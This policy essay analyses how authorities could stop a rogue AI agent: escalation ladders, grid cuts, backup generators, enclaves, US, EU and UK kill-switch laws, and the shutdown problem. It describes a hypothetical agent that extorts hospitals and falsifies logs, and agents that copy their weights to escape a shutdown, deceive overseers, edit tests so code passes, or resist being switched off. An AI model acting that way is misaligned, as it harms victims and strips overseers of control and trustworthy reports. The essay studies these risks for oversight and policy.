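Colgan and colleagues give each possible response its own owner, as CSET does with its levels, but they also put the responses in order. Authorities try the next one only when those above it in the table have failed. The "deployer" is the company that puts a developer's model to use. A colocation operator rents out space in a data centre to several companies.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
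|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
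| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't respond or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines outside US jurisdiction |

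Cutting the grid connection is the last resort because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. If one copy of a model runs on 50 chips that each use about a kilowatt, it accounts for one six-hundredth of the load in a 30-megawatt data centre, but disconnecting the site cuts power to everything else too.

The last rung matters only if the other five have failed. If each failed in one emergency out of ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 100,000 emergencies. Colgan and colleagues argue that the failures would not be independent. A developer might be unwilling or unable to act. The system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge and falsifying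 what they see.

This is a good reason not to multiply the probabilities. But it also weakens the case for cutting the power, because a system that can defeat five kinds of control at once can probably also copy itself to another building.

### A rogue agent on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, rather than a threat to civilisation, where officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

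In their example, a developer licenses a closed model to a medium-sized firm, which fine-tunes it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines that run it. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting money from them. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

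The developer's inability to shut down the model is the most realistic part of this example, because it follows from an ordinary contract and requires no cunning from the agent. The failure of rung 4 is harder to believe. A colocation operator has little reason to protect one customer's machines once it learns that they are attacking hospitals, and it can switch off that customer's racks without affecting anyone else's. Cutting the grid connection matters only if the operator refuses or doesn't respond. Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic option would then be to go through the courts, and they call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop".

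They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

### Finding the building

Serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. A utility can measure how much electricity a building uses, but it can't tell which model is running inside. The 50-kilowatt copy in the earlier example would not stand out from the normal variation in a 30-megawatt site's power use.

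Billing records might lead investigators to the firm's rented machines, as long as the agent has not rented others in the firm's name. If it has, investigators need to find every site. With five sites and a 90% chance of finding each in time, they have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding all five, assuming the searches succeed or fail independently.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

A data centre normally keeps running when its grid supply is cut. Its computers draw power through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries take over almost instantly when the voltage drops. The batteries usually last only minutes, but diesel generators can start and pick up the load in that time.

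Colgan and colleagues point to two large events, in 2024 and 2026, in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Both happened in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector on a 230-kilovolt transmission line failed, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. Six faults followed, none longer than 66 milliseconds, during which the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid because the data centres' own controls moved it to backup power. The American Public Power Association reports that no utility equipment disconnected the load.

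*Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the load came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, and that each point lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) explains that each site's equipment counts voltage dips and, after too many, keeps the site on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

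The 2026 event was more than twice as large. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) told a committee of PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, that a fault on another 230-kilovolt line at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July had led about 3,800 megawatts of load to switch to backup power. It was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced. The local utility, Dominion Energy, stressed that it had not disconnected anyone, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

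In both events the sites disconnected themselves from the grid and could reconnect when they chose. The events are good evidence that backup systems can take over thousands of megawatts without warning, but they don't show how long the sites could have kept running if a utility had refused to reconnect them.

The answer depends mainly on fuel. Sites often store enough diesel for a day or two. A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 30-megawatt site uses about 8,100 litres an hour, and a store of 400,000 litres lasts

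400,000 / 8,100 = 49 hours.

A tanker carrying 30,000 litres would extend this by 3.7 hours, so six or seven deliveries a day would keep the site running indefinitely. If the operator switched off nine-tenths of its machines, the original fuel could last almost three weeks, or somewhat less because generators are less efficient at low load. A government trying to stop one model this way would have to keep out the tankers and wait for the fuel to run out, and the operator would decide which machines to run in the meantime.

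Operators also have financial reasons to practise running without the grid. The power company NRG Energy estimates that a large Texan data centre can save $33.4 million in transmission charges by staying off the grid for one well-chosen hour a year, according to CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts*. Some sites do this by starting their generators.

Some new sites will have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered data centres planned for West Texas, one by Amazon (7.6 gigawatts) and one by Microsoft with the oil company Chevron (about 2 gigawatts). Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines for its own sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. A site that burns gas from a pipeline doesn't run out of fuel after two days, but it usually has little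 in reserve. At such a site, the gas supplier would be better placed than an electric utility to cut the power.

### Who could order the cut

A month before the white paper appeared, RAND's Michael Vermeer was more optimistic about halting AI in a single building. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he listed pulling a plug, cutting the power and blocking internet access as possible methods. Much of the disagreement depends on who is trying to stop the machines. Somebody with access to the building's electrical room can open the breakers and shut down the generators within minutes. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with officials outside the building, who need a legal basis to order somebody else to act.

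Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) reports that the rules for the power grid don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but a rogue agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited.

The federal government can act quickly in an electricity shortage. In June 2026, PJM asked the Energy Department for an emergency order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act that would let it direct large customers to run on their backup generators instead of the grid (PJM, 2026). It requested the order by noon on 30 June, to take effect just before midnight. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reported that by 3 July the department was telling East Coast data centres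 to do this. The measure frees grid electricity for air conditioning while the data centres keep running, so it is not a model for halting them.

After disconnecting the grid, officials would still have to order the operator to turn off its generators. An operator willing to obey that order would presumably have switched off the rogue system when first asked, so disconnecting the grid adds little when the operator cooperates. If the operator refuses, the machines will keep running until the generators run out of fuel.

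Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals, such as the kill-switch bills before Congress, for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This seems right about electricity, since the generators could keep running even if a law authorised an official to order a disconnection.

### What the other tenants lose

A utility can usually cut power only to a whole building or a larger area. If the building in Colgan and colleagues' example also housed a hospital's records and a bank's payment system, both would shut down along with the rogue agent.

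The data centre's other tenants wouldn't go down at once, because the generators that keep the agent running also power them. They would have perhaps two days to move their work if somebody told them that the cut was deliberate and the fuel would run out. Without that warning, they might assume that the grid would soon be back, and lose their in-flight requests when the generators stopped.

Companies outside the building can suffer too, as some of Cologix's customers did in August 2026. Service may also stay down long after the electricity returns. Nebius needed up to 22 hours to recover from a brief interruption, and a cut of several days would give operators more to repair.

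Disconnecting many sites at once could disturb the grid. In July 2026, the loss of the first group of data centres raised voltages, which made another 1,099 megawatts of data centres switch to backup power, according to PJM. Total load on its system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and operators needed nine minutes to bring the balance between supply and demand back within its limit. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, had warned after the 2024 event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that ordinary faults could cause large losses of this kind.

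That risk is small for a single site. Even the largest load lost at one connection point in 2024, 85 megawatts, is less than 0.1% of PJM's load on the morning of the 2026 event. For a whole region, grid operators would need to reduce generation as sites disconnected, which again takes time and planning. PJM is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during brief disturbances (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). These standards would make accidental mass disconnections less likely, but they wouldn't prevent a site from using its generators after a deliberate cut.

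### What a custodian could do instead

An enclave would have given the developer in Colgan and colleagues' example the control it lacked. Suppose the developer had supplied the weights only to an attested enclave on the rented machines, under a lease that the developer's server had to renew every ten minutes. When the developer learned of the attacks, it could have refused the next renewal. The model would have stopped accepting queries within ten minutes, even with the generators running. The developer would not have needed a court order or the building operator's help, and the other tenants would not have been affected.

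The firm would also have had to fine-tune the model inside the enclave, or it would have had an unprotected copy of the altered weights. The developer would still have needed to find out about the attacks. An enclave that reported usage directly to the developer would have bypassed the firm's falsified logs, but the developer couldn't have told from a count of queries what they were for. The developer might also have hesitated to act for fear of losing a customer, which is one reason Colgan and colleagues give for failures higher on the ladder. Their analysis excludes controls on the model itself, so it doesn't assess this remedy.

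An enclave would also let the custodian keep the model offline after the power returns, because the enclave needs the custodian's key to load the model again. A firm with unprotected weights on disk could restart its agent immediately.

Neither method stops a copy of the weights running on somebody else's machines. The enclave makes such a copy harder to obtain, because neither the firm nor an agent using the firm's accounts can read the weights. But if somebody breaks the enclave and extracts them, the authorities have to find the building where the copy is running. The agent may not need a copy, since its harness can switch to a different company's model.

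Colgan and colleagues accept this limit. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The backup fuel makes the comparison worse, because the agent can keep trying until the machines actually stop. The cut therefore helps only if

time to move > time to detect + time to find the site + time to get an order + time on backup power.

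The right-hand side could easily exceed a week, while moving can take much less time. At one gigabit per second, an agent with access to a terabyte of unprotected weights could send them to another site in about 2.2 hours, although it would still need suitable hardware there.

Authorities who can reach the site's network providers should therefore cut its connections before its electricity, as the ladder's order implies. Generators can't restore a network connection, and the agent can't leave or continue its attacks if every connection is down. The machines also keep their memory, as at Guillotine's third level. But every carrier that serves the building must cooperate, and Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to compel carriers no more dependable than those over electricity.

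## Laws that let a government order a model stopped

Colgan and colleagues found no quick, lawful way for US officials to cut a data centre's power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export rules to halt two of Anthropic's models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's conclusion that the US government has enormous power over advanced models but no coherent standard for using it.

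Several bills would create a power specifically for ordering a model stopped. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) sets out the fullest procedure. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026.

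Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The incident gave the bill much of its publicity, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the main provisions predate the disclosure.

The bill is not law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

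### Who would have to keep a switch

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, but only if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

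The definition also fits a cloud company that earns enough from serving another company's model, though news reports usually describe the duty as falling on developers. The Secretary may give orders only to a covered company, so stopping a Claude model everywhere might take separate orders to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, unless Anthropic asked the other three to act, as it asked Amazon in June. The Secretary could not give orders to a host that earned only $400 million from the model.

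The revenue test may not cover newly released models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the Secretary could not have ordered Anthropic to stop Fable 5 until 2027. The sponsors presumably meant the combined revenue of all a company's covered models, but the text is unclear.

The cost test could also release models from the law as computing gets cheaper. Suppose developing a model took 50 million hours of chip time. At $2.50 an hour, this costs $125 million, and the law applies. If the price later falls to $1.90, the same computing costs $95 million. The bill doesn't specify which date's price to use, so the developer could argue that the model is no longer covered, although it is as dangerous as before. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter,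 which would give officials a chance to correct these problems.

### What the switch would have to do

Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end all users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The third ability lets a company cut off one malicious customer while other customers keep their access. The bill doesn't define the difference between shutting a system down and stopping its answers. This could matter because a suspended copy gives no answers but can be running again within seconds.

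The draft AI Kill Switch Act tells the Secretary to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including throttling a model, disabling a capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary could still leave these measures out of the rules. Clients would lose most from that omission, because the milder measures would keep some service running. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* overstates the draft by listing reducing a model's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities that companies would have to maintain.

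The company, not the government, would operate the switch. Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency. This avoids creating a government control that an intruder could steal, but the order would stop the model only if the company obeys and its switch works.

### What would justify an order

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order. The Secretary would have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing, in one of four forms:

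- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include altering its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

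Only the second form requires any harm, and the fourth is very broad. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a faulty program, and the agent instead edits the test so that the program passes. The agent has pursued a goal that nobody intended. The Secretary could hardly shut a model down for this, because the response must be proportionate to the incident. But the company would have to report the incident within 15 days, and a popular programming agent might lead to thousands of such reports, so the rules would need to set a minimum level of seriousness.

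The bill also applies only after an incident has happened, so it would probably not have authorised the halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak in a test, and nobody reported that the model had escaped control or caused damage. An official who feared a future attack would still need another law, such as the export rules. The bill does not limit the use of those rules, so the government could still choose them over the bill's more orderly procedure.

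The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill exempts structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exemption may not have applied, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing it exempts, as taking place in a controlled environment, and an agent that is attacking another company has left that environment. The third-party requirement is harder to overcome, because a model that only OpenAI's own staff can use is not available to third parties. This is a serious gap, since companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

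### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried the order out, all "as soon as practicable". Officials would then check compliance through an audit, operating data or an inspection.

The duty to preserve the weights rules out erasing the only copy. It keeps the evidence for investigators and makes a restart possible. The duty to notify means clients would learn that the halt was deliberate. But the bill does not require notice beforehand, so clients might learn of the order only after their requests had started to fail.

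The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would fail. The company would have to keep the model halted while it waited for a decision, which could take up to seven days from the order. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill gives clients no right to do either, so a client such as Legion LegalTech would have to find another law to sue under.

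An order would have no expiry date, and the bill doesn't say who may lift it or when. Presumably the Secretary could withdraw an order and the court could set it aside. Under the Federal Power Act, by contrast, emergency orders that conflict with environmental rules expire after 90 days unless the Energy Department renews them. A similar limit here would make officials justify extending a halt, instead of leaving the company to prove that it should end.

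The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Either fine would first require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The smallest company that meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its covered models, so the higher fine would be almost 15 times that amount. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, so the same fine would take about 11% of it. A very large company could in principle afford to ignore an order for a while, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

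The bill also excuses any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late report or a faulty log. But if a company receives an order during an attack, its switch fails, and its engineers take three weeks to repair it, the company might have committed no violation under this wording. The draft doesn't require companies to test their switches beforehand, although the Secretary could add this by rule. A yearly drill on a small share of traffic would find many such defects before an emergency.

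### Rival proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

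This would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurred, or stop a model that the company had never released. Lieu's bill covers neither situation. But officials would have to predict a catastrophe, which is harder to prove, or to disprove in court, than an incident that has already happened. If Congress passed both bills, two departments could halt the same model for different reasons, and a company might need both to agree before restarting it.

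Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy would let the companies decide whether to use it. The bill would therefore help if a company wanted to stop its model but lacked the means, but it would not compel a company that refused.

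On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement might reach AI throughout the economy and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused because it would delay the bill. Paul's objection blocked the request, and the Senate did not vote on the bill's merits.

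Paul's concern applies less to Lieu's bill, whose financial thresholds exclude nearly every maker of medical software. But a doctor's software may depend on a model that the bill covers. The software's maker would not have to build a switch, but it could still lose service if the model were shut off.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Companies would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, so the government could keep such a model off the market without issuing an order. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

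None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the president prefers voluntary measures and objects to anything that might hold the industry back. A switch does have support in both parties. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, the Republican representative Brett Guthrie joined Lieu in backing one in October, and both hoped to pass something before the session ended.

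### California's vetoed shutdown duty

California came close to requiring a switch two years before the federal bills. In August 2024, its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Unlike Lieu's bill, SB 1047 calculated the training cost using computing prices at the start of training, so a later fall in prices would not have exempted a model.

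SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. This definition avoided an impossible duty, since no developer can recall weights that other people have downloaded. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, where a medium-sized firm turns a licensed model into an agent on rented machines, the developer would have had no duty to stop the agent. The bill would have partly filled this gap by requiring data centre operators to be able to shut down the resources used by any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

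Lieu's bill has no separate duty for data centres, and the firm in the example would probably earn too little to be covered. The Secretary could send the developer an order, but the developer couldn't carry it out unless it had kept some control over the licensed copy, for example through an enclave.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided when to use the switch. It would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a written safety protocol and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction.

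Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the $100 million threshold in Lieu's bill. It supports revising the threshold regularly but is a weak argument against having a switch on the largest models.

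In September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that Associated Press describes as speeding up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Oversight might uncover a reason to stop a model, but it does not in itself include the power to order a halt. MeriTalk reports that on 23 September Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI that the state buys, including consideration of a kill switch for certain systems. A state can put a kill switch requirement in its contracts without a new law, but the clause would normally protect only the state's own services.

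### Stop buttons and market withdrawal in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two controls for stopping AI, one for the people who use a high-risk system and one for the European Commission.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. For example, an agent that had disabled an alarm should switch it back on before stopping.

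This button stops one application. If a company uses a hosted model to rank job applicants, a manager who presses it stops the ranking, but the model keeps answering the provider's other clients. The manager doesn't need permission and can restart the ranking later.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole, if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. A provider that doesn't comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

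The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models themselves. A withdrawal prevents further supply, and a recall can include disabling a system that customers already have. For a hosted model, withdrawal might mean closing it to new customers, while a recall would cut off existing ones. The Commission would need to tell the provider which it wanted.

The procedure is slower than the American one. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue, in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Act also applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible. It must also state the exact grounds for the measure. Under that requirement, Anthropic would have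 had a stronger objection to the lack of detail in the Commerce Department's letter.

An order under Article 93 would also be easier to obey without stopping the model for everyone. A provider would have to identify which customers are in the EU, not each person's nationality, and it could do so fairly accurately from billing addresses and network locations.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including under Article 93, since 2 August 2026. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from that same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

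### A rejected power in the United Kingdom

The June suspension cut British clients off without warning. Mondaq reports that an MP proposed an amendment to forthcoming UK legislation to address the risk of a superintelligent system escaping human control. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title quotes an argument against acting alone, that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm a country that had stopped its own.

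That argument has some force, since most of the advanced models that British clients use come from American companies. A British power would be limited, but it could still let the government stop a model from running in a British data centre, or block British customers from using it, while officials dealt with an attack.

Ministers do have export powers. According to Mondaq, the Export Control Act 2002 covers some software and technology with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. Like the American rules, these controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology in the country. They might stop a British company from offering a dangerous model abroad but would not directly stop it from using the model in Britain.

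### How the powers compare

The table covers the measures with the clearest procedures, with the June letter for comparison.

| Measure | Who decides | On what evidence | What stops | Notice to clients | Who can lift the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | The Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Anything from one account to the whole model | After the order, where practicable | Not stated, presumably the Secretary or a court |
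| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer | Conditions in its own safety protocol | Training and all copies that it controls | None specified | The developer |
| EU, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | One high-risk application | None specified | The organisation using the system |
| EU, Article 93 | The European Commission | A breach of the model rules, or a serious concern about systemic risk | The model's availability in the EU | None specified | The Commission or an EU court |
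| Export letter, June 2026 | The US Commerce Department | The department's own unpublished assessment | Foreign nationals' access, and in practice everyone's | None | The Commerce Department |

None of the five guarantees clients a warning before the halt. A warning would often defeat the purpose, because it could also alert an attacker or give a rogue agent time to move. But not every halt is an emergency, and if the Commission withdrew a model because its provider had failed to produce required documents, it could safely give customers a month to switch.

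### Why a company might not use its own switch

The simplest argument for letting a government order a halt is that the company loses money when it stops a model, while much of the harm from leaving the model running falls on other people. Halting all of Anthropic's models could cost it up to $184 million a day in revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company in that position has good reason to wait for more evidence, even if its staff are honest and worried. Anthropic would not have stopped Fable 5 in June without the order, whoever was right about the model.

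A company may also be too slow to stop its model. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that an outsider who notices a serious problem could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people at the developer and persuade them to act. It wants governments to have their own switches and suggests that an international one could also be built.

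A government can also stop several companies' models at once, which no developer can do. This would help against a rogue agent that can switch to another company's model. If officials ordered every large provider to block the agent's accounts and its pattern of use, the agent would have far fewer models to switch to. Lieu's bill allows orders this narrow, but the Secretary would need a covered incident involving each company's system, and the order wouldn't apply to smaller hosts.

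Lieu's bill is less convincing as a remedy for slowness. A company has up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the Secretary must then consult two other officials before giving an order. If the government relied on the report, an agent could have more than two weeks to do damage or copy itself elsewhere. Victims and security researchers might alert CISA sooner, but the bill would allow a faster response if it required an initial report within hours, as long as the rules first excluded trivial incidents.

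The sponsors mostly present the bill as a basic precaution. One supporter, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that no law guarantees the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another predicts that companies with good shutdown controls will win customers in riskier markets, and that the bill would therefore speed up the industry. That is plausible for a bank choosing an agent, but a customer mostly wants a switch it controls itself, and the bill gives the decision to the company and the Secretary.

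### Objections to a public switch

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who may give the order and reasonable about what it may stop. It is weakest on when a halt is justified, because almost any unintended behaviour could count as a loss of control and the bill sets no standard of proof.

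If the power to halt a model is loosely defined, an official could misuse it to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to help a competitor. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026 using a purchasing law previously aimed at foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The case shows that retaliation is a realistic concern, but also that a court can restrain the government.

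The sponsors answer that the government's response would be proportionate. The Secretary could begin by slowing a model and would have to match the response to the incident. Lieu told the October meeting that the bill would not dictate how companies build their models. The duty to report to Congress and the right to go to court are further safeguards, but they would work better if each order lapsed after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A company could win in court after two months and still have lost two months of business. An expiry date would make a weak case harder to sustain and would barely hinder the response to a real emergency.

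The second objection is that a legal switch may create false confidence. TechRound warns that a power to stop a model has no practical effect if the model's abilities have already spread or nobody has built the technical means to use it. Colgan and colleagues criticize such bills for neglecting how to carry out a halt, but this is only partly fair to Lieu's bill, which does deal with the technical means. However, Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article posted by his office. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose models the article gives as an example, could not recall copies that people had downloaded.

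The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A legal duty to maintain a switch would not help if the switch depended on those passwords. This is a good argument for requiring a switch that works independently of the model's servers, such as a key or approval held on another machine, but not for going without one. A switch could do serious harm if an attacker triggered it or officials used it carelessly, but the bill leaves the controls with each company, so an intruder would have to break into several to stop every large model.

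The third objection is that stopping a model could harm the services that depend on it. A hospital that uses one to sort urgent cases could suffer more from a sudden halt than from the fault that led to it. The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether to require a move to a backup or an earlier version. In June, Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute for Fable 5. But an earlier model may share the flaw that led to the order, especially if the two had similar training. The Secretary would then have to stop both or accept the risk of leaving one running.

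The bill doesn't require the Secretary to find out who depends on a model before ordering a halt, and the company often doesn't know, because other businesses resell the model's answers. With a register of critical services that use each covered model, officials could warn a hospital a few minutes before the halt, or leave its account open while they closed the rest. The register would need to include foreign hospitals too, because a US order could stop their service just as quickly, and the people who rely on them would have no vote in the United States.

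## Whether a model would accept being switched off

A government can order a company to stop a model, and the company can do so without the model's cooperation by withholding the keys, approvals or power the model needs. But operators also stop AI agents by sending them a message during a task, which works only if the agent obeys. Theorists have looked for designs that give a system no reason to resist, and experimenters have measured how often language models comply.

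### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The concern is that a system that maximises some score will usually score higher if it keeps running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent a shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death.

They set out five requirements for a system with a shutdown button. It should

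- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- not try to prevent the press;
- not press the button itself or cause somebody else to;
- build other systems only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Rewarding the system for shutting down when someone presses the button removes its incentive to influence the press only if the reward equals what it expects from carrying on. Suppose it expects 10 points from finishing its work. If shutting down earns 2 points, the system gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it earns 50, the system gains by provoking them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. The reward would also have to change as the work goes well or badly, because the system's expectation changes too.

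Utility indifference continuously adjusts a system's reward so that shutting down and continuing to run are worth the same to it. Soares and colleagues analysed one version and found that the system would give up no reward, however small, to preserve its ability to shut down. If it wrote software for construction machinery, it would leave out the stop command whenever that saved any effort. A hosted agent that stops on request but leaves its deletion program running would fail in much the same way.

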